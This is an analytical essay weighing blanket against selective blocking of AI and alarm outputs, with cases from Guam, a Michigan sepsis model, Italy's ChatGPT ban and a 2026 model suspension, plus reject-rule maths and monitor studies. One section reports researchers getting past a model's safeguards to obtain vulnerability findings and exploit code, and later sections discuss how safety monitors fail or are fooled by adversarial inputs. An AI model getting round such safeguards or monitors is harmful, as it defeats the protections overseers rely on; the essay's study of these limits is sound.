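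The narrower step was to adjust the settings so that the system produced fewer false alerts but still covered the approaches. The FAA did this and restored the warning on 23 August 1997, 17 days after the crash. The system still produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day, and work to reduce them continued. At that rate, controllers would have heard roughly 16,000 nuisance alarms in the 30 months the ring was in force. If each took ten seconds to dismiss, they would have spent about 45 hours on them. Nobody at the FAA could have predicted that a 747 would crash in the suppressed area, but they knew the system existed to prevent such crashes.

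### A sepsis alert in Michigan

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alert, which used the original version of Epic's prediction model. Finlayson and colleagues described the decision in a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and one of them chaired the committee that made it. The model had been built on data from before the pandemic. Covid-19 changed who was in hospital and weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model raised many false alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues found the same problem in 24 US hospitals, where sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the pandemic while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

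The hospital withdrew the alert for all its patients, including those without Covid. Whether this was a serious loss depends on how useful the alert had been before the pandemic. Wong, Otles and colleagues were independent of Epic, though some were researchers at the same hospital. They tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays there from late 2018 to late 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). It flagged 6,971 stays, of which only about one in eight involved sepsis.

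Even a correct alert was often useless, because doctors were already treating the patient. The model identified just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients it flagged. That is about 17 patients a month over the ten and a half months of the study. The alert could have helped roughly that many people at most, since a doctor would still have had to notice and act on it.

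Seventeen patients a month is a lot for a disease in which delay can be fatal. But staff would have had to find them among more than 650 flagged patients a month, and in April 2020 the model was producing far more alerts per patient than before. Nurses and doctors checking those alerts would have had less time for people with Covid. The model's advice deserved little trust even on the patients it was built for, so this block probably did much less harm than Guam's.

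The hospital could have raised the threshold or kept the alert only on wards without Covid patients. The second option would have been hard in April 2020, when tests were scarce and doctors often didn't know who was infected. The hospital could also have hidden the alerts but kept calculating the scores, so that it could see when the alerts became useful again.

The committee retired the model. Epic's second version later proved more accurate. A hospital that concludes from one bad model that sepsis alerts don't work might miss such an improvement.

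### Italy's block of ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout the country in response. The authority objected that the company had no proper legal basis for using personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. It also cited a recent leak of some users' data and ChatGPT's false statements about people. Most of these concerns were unrelated to the quality of ChatGPT's advice, but the block removed its help with everything from cooking to programming.

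The loss is easiest to study among programmers, because many publish their work on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, then recovered. If it returned exactly to its earlier level, each programmer lost about one working day's output over the four-week block.

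Programmers probably hadn't come to depend on ChatGPT for half their work in the four months since its release. Part of the drop may have come from time they spent finding ways around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a significant increase in the use of tools for bypassing censorship, and argue that such adaptation causes short-term disruption.

Their later study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found more mixed effects. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more during the block, possibly because ChatGPT had been distracting them, while experienced programmers did less of some routine work, such as closing reported issues. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) used a short window of data and estimated that Italian users' productivity fell by 8.7% just after the ban. The studies used different samples and measures of output, and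 the block was too short to show what programmers would have lost over a year. Together, the studies suggest a modest loss for some people and perhaps a small gain for others.

Workarounds also make the loss look smaller than it would be under an unavoidable block. Suppose a quarter of the programmers who used ChatGPT kept using it through a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. If the average fall in output was 8.7% and these programmers lost nothing, the others lost 8.7 / 0.75 = 11.6%. The true share is unknown. Bonabi and colleagues found that Italian searches for "VPN" rose during the ban and fell back afterwards, but searches don't show who used one or whether they were programmers. Many companies forbid VPNs on their networks, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out, so people may have found it easier to get around the block at home than at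 work.

These workarounds defeated part of the block's purpose. People in Italy who reached ChatGPT through a VPN were still giving OpenAI their data, and the company had less reason to treat them as Italian users.

The authority could have ordered specific changes by a deadline while the service kept running. In April it published a list of such changes, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for people who objected to the use of their data for training. None of these changes required blocking the chatbot's answers, though the threat of a block may have made OpenAI act faster. Measures of programmers' output do not capture that benefit.

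### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A more recent suspension shows how much the loss depends on what people can use instead. The US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a language model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

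The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension was also far wider than the original concern, because people who wanted help with a spreadsheet lost access along with those looking for software weaknesses.

Anthropic's tests suggest that the block prevented little harm. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government had to act before the tests were complete.

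The narrower step was a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic trained one during the suspension and says it stops the technique from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the company tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The drawback is that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

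The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to Anthropic's security commitments, so the classifier alone may not have been enough to end the suspension.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, measured what programmers lost when Fable 5 was suspended for 19 days. She followed 297 developers on GitHub who had used Fable 5 during its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. During the suspension, most of the first group's work moved to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 percentage points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability.

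Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) that were merged, or accepted into the project, within seven days. The share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, after allowing for changes in the comparison group. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. Each developer opened about five pull requests a day during the suspension, or 95 over 19 days. On the central estimate, about one fewer of these was merged within seven days because of the suspension, and at the top of the interval about four fewer.

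Several features of the study could hide a larger loss:

- Before Fable 5's release, 92.7% of these developers' pull requests were already merged within a week, so a better model could raise the share by 7.3 points at most.
- In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had done 95% of the merging themselves. A merge therefore mostly shows that the author was satisfied, and says little about the quality of the code or how long it took to write.
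- Fable 5 came back with the new classifier, which sent some requests to Opus 4.8. This made the period after the suspension more like the suspension itself.

Hua also compared the weeks before Fable 5's release with the suspension. The developers had no access to Fable 5 in either period, but the merge rate still differed by 2.6 points. That difference could also be due to chance, but it is larger than the estimated effect of Fable 5. The study therefore rules out a large fall in merged work, but not a small one.

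Developers named Fable 5 in 82.3% of their pull requests in its first three days, and in 26.9% after the suspension. This fall is weak evidence of how useful they found the model. They may have found that they didn't need it, but Anthropic had also limited how much of it subscribers could use and, from 8 July, charged them separately for it.

Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI models tasks that the older model can already do. If so, they lost little from the suspension because they had a close substitute. A controller in Guam had no comparable substitute for an alarm that covered the approach. The result doesn't cover people who used Fable 5 for other work, or the organisations that used Mythos 5 to defend their software. Those organisations may have lost more, since Anthropic had given them that model for tasks that Fable 5's safeguards blocked.

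### Why Guam's block lasted so long

Italy's block lasted four weeks and the suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, while Guam's warning was out of use for two and a half years. The FAA called the change temporary but set no end date. When it installed new software at Guam in April 1996, it carried the ring over from the old version. Without an end date, nobody had to decide whether to keep the ring, so it stayed in place by default.

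There was also little record of the decision. The NTSB found no document of the agreement to suppress the alerts, and the FAA could not explain the specific reasons for the change. In July 1995, FAA evaluators noted that the warning was suppressed and that a notice had told pilots so, but investigators never found the notice. The evaluators listed the suppression as information only, so nobody had to act on it. The next evaluation, in April 1997, did not mention it.

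After the crash, the FAA surveyed staff at ten sites with the same kind of warning system, and air traffic staff disagreed about who had the authority to adjust its settings. FAA test flights also found a suppressed area at Florence, South Carolina, that the agency had not known about, so Guam was not the only place where part of the system was off without anyone in charge keeping track of it.

The other three blocks were better on these points. In Michigan, a committee was responsible for the model, and one of its members explained the decision in print. Italy's regulator acted publicly and set out what OpenAI had to do to end the block. The suspension of Fable 5 was public from the first day, and Anthropic and the government worked on conditions for lifting it.

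People also notice some losses sooner than others. Someone who can't open ChatGPT knows at once and can complain, but a controller who hears no alarm may assume that every aircraft is at a safe height. Guam's controllers also had a reason to welcome the block, because it spared them nuisance alarms. An organisation that switches off a warning therefore can't rely on its users to report the harm.

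The losses from a block can be estimated while it is still in force. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first study of the ChatGPT ban is dated 20 April 2023, eight days before access returned. But Hua collected most of the data on Fable 5 four months after the suspension, and the best figures for Michigan come from patients treated before the pandemic. The Guam investigators needed only a simulation with the original settings to find the missing 64 seconds. The FAA could have run recorded flights through the same settings in 1995, counted the real and false alerts near the airport, and tried adjustments until the false ones were tolerable.

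## When is it better to block some outputs than all of them?

The FAA could have adjusted Guam's altitude warning instead of suppressing nearly all of it. For each case, an organisation can compare the loss (in errors, money or harm) it expects if a person sees the output with the loss it expects if she decides without it. It should show the output if that leads to the smaller loss. A blanket block is right only if nearly every output would make decisions worse, or if nobody can tell well enough which ones would.

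### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose an AI advises people on 1,000 cases. It is right on 97% of the 900 familiar cases, which resemble its training data, and on 60% of the 100 unfamiliar ones. People working alone are right on 85% of each kind, and they follow any advice they see. Blocking advice only on unfamiliar cases requires a detector to identify them. An imperfect detector might catch 80% of them and wrongly block 10% of the familiar cases.

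| | Errors on familiar cases | Errors on unfamiliar cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 27 | 40 | 67 |
| Blanket block | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Perfect selective block | 27 | 15 | 42 |
| Imperfect selective block | 37.8 | 20 | 57.8 |

With the imperfect block, people decide 170 cases alone and make 25.5 errors on them, then follow the AI on the other 830 and make 32.3 errors. The blanket block is the worst of the four policies because it prevents 25 errors on unfamiliar cases but causes 108 on familiar ones.

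These totals weight all errors equally. If an error on an unfamiliar case is *k* times as bad as one on a familiar case, the weighted total is 27 + 40*k* for showing everything, 135 + 15*k* for the blanket block and 37.8 + 20*k* for the imperfect selective block. The blanket block has a lower total than showing everything when *k* is above about 4.3, but a lower total than the imperfect selective block only when *k* is above about 19.4. At *k* = 5, an organisation that considered only the two extremes would choose the blanket block, with a total of 210, over showing everything, with 227, and would miss the selective block, with 137.8.

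The same figures show how good the detector has to be. If it catches a share *d* of the unfamiliar cases and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the familiar ones, the selective block is the cheapest of the three policies when *k* is between

4.32 × *f* / *d* and 4.32 × (1 − *f*) / (1 − *d*).

For the detector above, the range is 0.54 to 19.4. A detector that caught 95% of unfamiliar cases would raise the upper limit to about 78.

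The example also assumes that people follow bad advice as readily as good advice. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, had people predict whether defendants would reoffend. Participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong predictions on cases unfamiliar to the AI than on familiar ones. But when the task was to guess people's professions from short biographies, participants agreed with the AI more often on unfamiliar cases, so the effect depends on the task.

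The best policy could depend on how often people correct the AI's mistakes. If people in the example corrected half of the mistakes they saw on unfamiliar cases, showing everything would lead to 47 errors, while the imperfect selective block would lead to 53.8. Blocking good advice would then cause more errors than blocking bad advice prevented.

### Chow's reject rule

C. K. Chow studied the choice between answering and withholding an answer in papers from 1957 and 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a modern statement of his rule. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and withholding the answer costs *c*. If the system's best answer is right with probability *p*, showing it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. The system should therefore withhold the answer when

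*p* ≤ 1 − *c*.

In the example, withholding an answer leaves the case to a person who is wrong 15% of the time, so *c* is 0.15. The system should show answers that are more than 85% likely to be right, which means showing its advice on familiar cases and blocking it on unfamiliar ones.

The value of *c* can differ from case to case. If people were right only 55% of the time on unfamiliar cases, *c* would be 0.45 there and the threshold would fall to 55%. The AI's advice, which is right 60% of the time, would then be worth showing. Doubt about an output is therefore not enough reason to block it, because the person's own judgement may be worse.

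The rule doesn't need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if *c* is 0.2, it makes no difference whether an answer is 88% or 96% likely to be right, because both are above the threshold of 80%. Errors in the estimates matter when they put an answer on the wrong side of the threshold. If a system gives a score of 90% to answers that are right 75% of the time, a threshold of 85% lets them all through, and people in the example would do better alone.

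Errors in estimated probabilities are common enough to be a problem. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that nobody knows the exact probabilities in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off.

### Error against coverage

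Lowering the threshold lets a system answer more cases but usually increases its error rate. According to *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025), El-Yaniv and Wiener analysed this trade-off and called the approach selective classification. Researchers often plot the error rate on the answers shown against coverage, the share of cases answered. As coverage is reduced from 100%, the error rate falls steeply with a good detector but stays flat with one that blocks outputs at random.

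The curve does not show which coverage is best, because it leaves out what happens to the blocked cases. Here are the figures for the 1,000 cases, assuming a perfect detector that blocks all the unfamiliar cases before any familiar ones:

| Coverage | AI's error rate on the cases shown | Total errors, including people's |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7% | 67 |
| 95% | 4.9% | 54.5 |
| 90% | 3.0% | 42 |
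| 50% | 3.0% | 90 |
| 0% | – | 150 |

The AI's error rate is as low at 50% coverage as at 90%, but people make more than twice as many total errors at 50%. A company that reported only the error rate on the answers it showed could cut coverage much too far without noticing the harm.

### The value of showing an output

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, base their method on people's decisions instead of the AI's accuracy. They define the value of information for a case *x* as

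VoI(*x*) = *r*₀(*x*) − *r*₁(*x*),

where *r*₀ is the person's expected loss without the output and *r*₁ is her expected loss with it. If loss means the chance of an error, a value of 0.05 means that seeing the output makes an error 5 percentage points less likely. Giacchetta and colleagues prove that the best policy is to show an output when its value is above a threshold. The threshold is zero if the system can show as many outputs as it likes. If it can show only 30%, it should show the 30% with the highest values, leaving out any that would do harm.

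Nobody can observe this value directly, since a person can't judge the same case for the first time both with and without the output. The researchers estimate it from data in which some people judged each case with the output and others judged it without. They also estimate errors separately for each possible right answer. Suppose an email has a 30% chance of being fraudulent. Without advice, people miss 40% of such frauds and wrongly suspect 10% of such legitimate emails, so their chance of an error is

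0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 19%.

If advice changes those two error rates to 20% and 15%, the overall chance of an error falls by 2.5 percentage points, to 16.5%, even though the advice makes people worse at recognising legitimate emails.

Because the estimates can be wrong, a selective policy can do worse than a blanket block. Giacchetta's team prove a limit on how much worse. If the policy shows outputs on a share *B* of cases, uses a threshold λ, and has a typical (root-mean-square) estimation error of ε, it adds at most

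√*B* × ε − λ*B*

to the expected loss. With outputs on 36% of cases, an estimation error of 0.1 and a threshold of zero, it could add up to 6 percentage points to people's error rate. If the threshold were 0.1 at the same coverage, the limit would be 2.4 points. An organisation that doubts its estimates can therefore limit the damage by showing fewer outputs and demanding a larger expected benefit from each.

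Tests of the method used two sets of human judgements. In one, people decided whether emails were fraudulent, with or without an AI's prediction. In the other, they sorted noisy images into 16 categories, with or without an AI's short list of likely answers.

| | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 79% | 77% |
| Advice on every case | 76% | 85% |
| Best selective policy | 81% | 86% |

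On average, the advice harmed people in the email task and helped them in the image task. In both tasks, the selective policy did better than showing all the advice or blocking all of it, but only by a tiny margin. The email test set had about 200 emails, so a gain of two percentage points is about four emails. Giacchetta and colleagues also trained the policy five times but always tested it on the same cases, so their confidence intervals don't account for chance in which cases they used.

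An alternative policy showed the advice on the cases where a model's confidence was lowest. On emails, that policy never did better than showing no advice, because a case that is hard for a person may also be hard for the AI, and bad advice on a hard case doesn't help. The selective policy, by contrast, could leave out advice predicted to do harm.

Two further experiments, with 545 people in total, compared the policy with people's own choices. Each participant judged 20 emails or 20 images. Some could ask for advice on up to 6 or 14 of them, while for others the policy decided when to show it. On images, people were right 80% of the time when the policy chose and 77% when they chose for themselves. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

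People may have used advice less when they hadn't asked for it. On emails that the policy would have picked, participants' answers matched the advice 85% of the time when it appeared automatically and 96% when they had requested it. If people in the automatic group had always adopted the AI's prediction when they saw it, their accuracy would have been 85% instead of 82%. But people probably ask for advice when they have no firm opinion, which might explain the difference in how often they followed it. The experiments also had no groups that saw all of the advice or none of it, so they can't show whether the policy beats a blanket block with new participants.

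### How to find the doubtful cases

Few organisations have data on how people decide with and without each output, so most have to rely on signs that the AI itself is likely to be wrong. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) divide methods for detecting these signs into those that check the conditions of use, those that check the input and those that check the model. They tested one of each on a model that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft.

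The simplest limits are those on the conditions of use. The runway model was intended for clear daylight, within three nautical miles of the runway and inside a certain range of angles. A monitor can check such limits with fixed rules and separate sensors, so engineers can verify the monitor thoroughly. But it can't detect errors within the limits, and it can check only what it can measure. In this test it checked only the aircraft's position and angle, because the dataset had no weather or lighting data.

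Out-of-distribution detectors compare an input with the data the model learned from. Dario's team measured the brightness, colour saturation, level of detail and number of edges in each image, and rejected images with extreme values. Such a detector can block correct outputs and let wrong ones through, because a model may be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one. In heavy simulated fog, the model was wrong on 29% of images, but the detector rejected 95%. With moderate blur, the detector rejected every image, which had the same effect as blocking all of the model's output.

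A single unusual image may also matter less than a steady decline in reliability. In *Enhancing System Self-Awareness and Trust of AI*, Ullrich, Mujirishvili and Graichen (2025) combined an out-of-distribution detector with an estimate of an AI's reliability over time. They tested this combination in three simulated driving scenarios in which the AI predicted the movements of other road users.

The remaining methods use the model's own answers or internal calculations. The most common is to block answers with a low confidence score, which works badly if the model gives wrong answers high scores. Dario and colleagues instead checked whether the model's internal values resembled those behind its earlier correct answers. Their monitor did fairly well on ordinary images but poorly on disturbed ones. With the heaviest simulated camera noise, the model was wrong on 82% of images, and the monitor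 caught only 6% of those errors. They explain that anything that disturbs the model is also likely to disturb a monitor that depends on it.

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers with a guaranteed success rate. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) explains that the method uses a separate collection of cases with known answers to measure how poorly the model's scores tend to fit the right answer. For a new patient, it might then return "disease B or disease D" at a confidence level of 95%. Over many patients, the set will contain the right disease at least 95% of the time. An organisation could show the sets with one answer and block those with several.

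The guarantee holds only if the new cases are like the cases with known answers. Bellotti and Zhao give the example of a credit model that a bank built on older, mostly male customers and then applied to younger applicants with a higher share of women. The guarantee also covers all the sets together, not the ones an organisation chooses to show. If 60% of sets have two answers and are right 99% of the time, and the other 40% have one answer and are right only 89% of the time, the overall rate is still 95%. A hospital that wants 95% accuracy on the single answers it shows has to measure that separately.

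### Counting lost availability

A monitor that rejects many outputs will catch many errors, so researchers also need to count the good outputs it rejects. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed three measures. Safety gain is the harm a monitor prevents, residual hazard is the harm that remains, and availability cost is the useful work the monitor stops the system from doing. In the simplest version, these are the shares of cases in which the monitor rejects a wrong output, accepts a wrong output and rejects a right one, respectively.

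Dario and colleagues used this version for their runway monitors. On 2,212 ordinary images, the model was wrong 20.2% of the time. All three monitors together caught just under half of these errors, but they also rejected correct outputs on 31% of images. Their results imply the following rates:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Model's error rate on rejected images | Model's error rate on accepted images |
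|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Conditions of use | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

The monitors of inputs and conditions did little better than rejecting images at random, since the model was wrong almost as often on the images they accepted as on those they rejected. Using all three monitors lowered the error rate on accepted images by only 2.5 points and reduced coverage by about 41%. Catching half of the errors is less impressive given how many outputs the monitors blocked. Dario's team chose simple detectors to illustrate the types, and better ones might do much more. The team also concludes that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

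These simple measures can overstate how well blocking works when an output affects what happens next. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake for a pedestrian, with a monitor that stopped the car when the camera's view seemed unreliable. The monitor caught three quarters of the hazard and reduced availability by only 6.5% when each image was judged separately. But one false alarm stopped the car for the rest of a run. Over whole runs, the monitor prevented half of the accidents and reduced driving time by 80 percentage points.

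The false alarm rate can also be higher in use than in testing. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that stop and restart a simulated robot arm when it seems about to fail. The researchers set each monitor to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, but one type gave them in 26.5% of new runs on average. If the detector in the 1,000-case example wrongly blocked 26.5% of familiar cases instead of 10%, the selective block would lead to about 76 errors, more than showing everything.

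Most of the robot runs succeeded, and Ahmedt-Aristizabal's team assumed a penalty for restarting equal to ten times the duration of a typical successful run. Under these conditions, even a monitor that detected every failure immediately would be worth using only if it gave false alarms in fewer than 2.0–3.3% of successful runs.

*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes the extreme case of a monitor that warns about every input, and calls the monitored system safe but poorly performing. This is true only if whatever replaces the output is also safe. In another of Guerin's tests, a drone had to make an emergency landing. If the monitor rejected every landing site, the drone stopped its motors and came down by parachute wherever it was. Rejecting a good site could therefore make people on the ground less safe.

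### The best case for a blanket block

A blanket block can be the best choice if no signal separates good outputs from bad ones. In the 1,000-case example, a detector that blocks familiar and unfamiliar cases at the same rate has *f* equal to *d*, so both limits on *k* are 4.32 and no value of *k* makes a selective block the best policy. If bad outputs do enough harm, the organisation should block everything until it has a better detector. The runway monitors suggest that detectors may fail to separate good outputs from bad more often than one might expect.

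Blocking only some outputs is riskier when failures happen together. In the runway test, camera noise disturbed both the model and the monitor of its internal values, so the monitor missed most errors when errors were most common. A fault that affects many cases at once can also overwhelm the people who would normally correct the errors. A hospital may cope with two wrong diagnoses a day but not with 60 in a morning, even if the yearly total is the same. One remedy is a second detector that doesn't depend on the model. The out-of-distribution detector in the runway test rejected every image with the heaviest noise. Such a detector blocks all outputs during the disturbance and allows them again when the images return to normal.

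Attackers can deliberately cause failures. Dario and colleagues mention inputs that attackers alter too slightly for people to notice but enough to mislead the model. A detector's success rate on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how well it will work against such attacks. Suppose attackers add cases to the original 1,000 that always fool both the detector and the AI, while people alone still judge 85% of them correctly. Each added case causes 1 error under the selective block and an average of 0.15 under the blanket block. With about 109 such cases, the blanket block becomes the better policy. An organisation that faces determined attackers should therefore consider how many attempts they can make, as well as how often the detector works.

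Irreversible harm strengthens the case because it makes *k* large and because a late warning is of little use. In one set of 66 failed robot runs, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found only 14 in which the robot was ever likely to succeed if it carried on. In those runs, the last point at which success was still likely typically came at step 44 of 220. One monitor's alarms came at step 133 on average. The runs were simulated, and the robot ran out of time without damaging anything, so they are only a rough analogy. But they show why a block on dangerous outputs has to work before anyone acts on those outputs.

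The risk of severe harm doesn't always favour a blanket block, because people deciding alone can also cause irreversible harm. At Guam, blocking the warnings removed protection against that kind of harm. The case for a blanket block is strongest when doing nothing is safe and the output itself creates the danger, such as an instruction that a machine will carry out automatically.

### Why an unknown fault calls for an end date

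An organisation that has just discovered a fault may not know how far it extends. Suppose the AI in the example has either the limited problem described above or a general one that makes it right only 60% of the time on all 1,000 cases. If the problem is general, the imperfect selective block still shows 830 outputs and leads to about 358 errors, compared with 150 under a blanket block. If the problem is limited, the selective block leads to 57.8. The blanket block is the better choice if the chance of a general fault is above

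(150 − 57.8) / (357.5 − 57.8) ≈ 31%.

A manager who thinks the two possibilities are equally likely should therefore block all outputs, even though blocking only some may turn out to be much better.

Unlike the other reasons for a blanket block, this one can be removed with a little work. The organisation could keep the AI running in the background and check 20 random outputs on familiar cases. It should find about one wrong answer at most if the problem is limited, and about eight if it is general. Finding no more than two would reduce the chance of a general fault from 50% to less than 1%. After that, keeping the blanket block would cause about 92 extra errors for each further 1,000 cases.

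A block's end date should depend on how long the check will take. A company that can verify answers the same day might need a block of a day or two, while a hospital waiting for biopsy results might need several weeks. Detecting subtler faults also takes larger samples. If the AI's accuracy had fallen from 97% to 90%, checking 20 outputs would not reliably reveal the change.

When the date comes, the organisation should narrow the block unless the check gave it a reason not to. If it found that no detector works or that attackers are exploiting the fault, it can renew the block and set a new date for testing a remedy. If it hasn't done the check, it knows no more than when the block began, and the person responsible should have to explain the missed check before extending the block.

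## How do people decide when an AI withholds some of its advice?

In the 1,000-case example, people got 85% of the blocked cases right, the same share as they would without an AI. Most simulations of selective blocking also treat decisions that people made without an AI as the decisions they would make after learning that the AI had abstained. But people who know that an AI withheld its advice on a case may wonder why, and may try harder or lose confidence. They may also think differently about the advice they still receive on other cases.

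Medical researchers have proposed hiding some AI advice without testing how clinicians decide when it is hidden. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, asked 40 clinicians to diagnose 200 knee ligaments from scans, with and without an AI's help. They used the results to predict when the AI would correct a clinician and when it would mislead one, and proposed hiding the diagnoses most likely to mislead. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated emergency doctors who accepted every AI warning about certain patients, such as those over 65, and 20% of the warnings about everyone else. If the system hid a prediction, the simulated doctor kept the original decision. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that hiding predictions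 from real doctors could affect their trust and decisions.

### When the AI defers to a doctor

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Heart failure, pneumonia and COPD, a chronic lung disease, often cause this condition. They can occur together and need different treatments, so the clinicians made three treatment decisions per patient, and the AI gave three predictions.

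The AI made 135 predictions about the 45 cases, which came from real patients. The researchers chose 28 predictions to withhold, only about 11% of which were correct. Each clinician treated three patients without the AI and then six with it. For those six patients, 125 randomly chosen clinicians saw all the predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any of the 28 withheld predictions. Before they could continue, these clinicians had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

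| | No AI | All predictions shown | Bad predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decisions with a bad prediction* | | | |
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| *Decisions with a good prediction* | | | |
| Correct treatment decisions | 76% | 81% | 83% |

Withholding the bad predictions brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but did not reduce missed treatments. If the AI deferred on 100 decisions and the patient needed the treatment in half of them, clinicians would miss about 21 needed treatments, compared with 15 or 16 without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that for these patients a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

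Selective blocking still gave the best results overall. When the accuracy figures are weighted by the number of good and bad predictions, clinicians would be right on about 73% of decisions without the AI, 75% with all its predictions and 77% with the bad ones withheld. A hospital that looked only at the blocked decisions might switch the AI off and lose the larger benefit on the other decisions.

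The evidence that deferral itself does harm is moderately strong. Chance could explain the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55%, but is less likely to explain the rise in missed treatments. However, the researchers had named diagnosis, not treatment, as their main outcome before they collected the data. Diagnostic accuracy recovered almost completely, to 62% when the AI deferred compared with 63% without the AI. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness or haste could account for some of the later mistakes.

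### Why clinicians might undertreat

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean that. Or the displayed predictions may have drawn their attention. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily, and a doctor may stop looking once she has found one cause.

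The second explanation suggests blocking all three predictions for a patient whenever one is doubtful. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues found in their X-ray study that most cases are best left entirely to either a radiologist or the AI. But the 23 patients with the 28 bad predictions also had 41 good ones. If blocking everything for these patients returned clinicians to their accuracy without AI, they would make about two more correct decisions where the prediction was bad and about three fewer where it was good. A hospital might still prefer this, since missed treatments may matter more than unneeded ones, but it would first have to count both kinds of error.

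Experience with AI may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without the AI to 43% when it deferred. Among the 78 who had used one, they rose only from 35% to 37%. People who have worked with such tools may better understand what a deferral means. But the experienced clinicians were also older, more often male and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference properly. Training clinicians on what a deferral means is worth trying, though the single confirmation question in this study was evidently not enough for everyone.

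The filter was also much better than any a hospital could expect to have. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so that they could study people's reactions separately from the filter's mistakes. A real filter would let more bad predictions through and block more good ones, as the runway monitors did. The clinicians were also answering an online survey of about 20 minutes, and no patient depended on their answers.

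### What a loss of accuracy does to the 1,000-case example

In Jabbour's study, people were seven percentage points less accurate when the AI's advice was blocked than when they had no AI. The same drop in the 1,000-case example would lower people's accuracy on blocked cases from 85% to 78%. The imperfect detector blocks the AI's advice on 90 familiar and 80 unfamiliar cases, and people still follow the AI on the other 830.

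| | Errors on familiar cases | Errors on unfamiliar cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show everything | 27 | 40 | 67 |
| Blanket block | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Selective block, people 85% right on blocked cases | 37.8 | 20 | 57.8 |
| Selective block, people 78% right on blocked cases | 44.1 | 25.6 | 69.7 |

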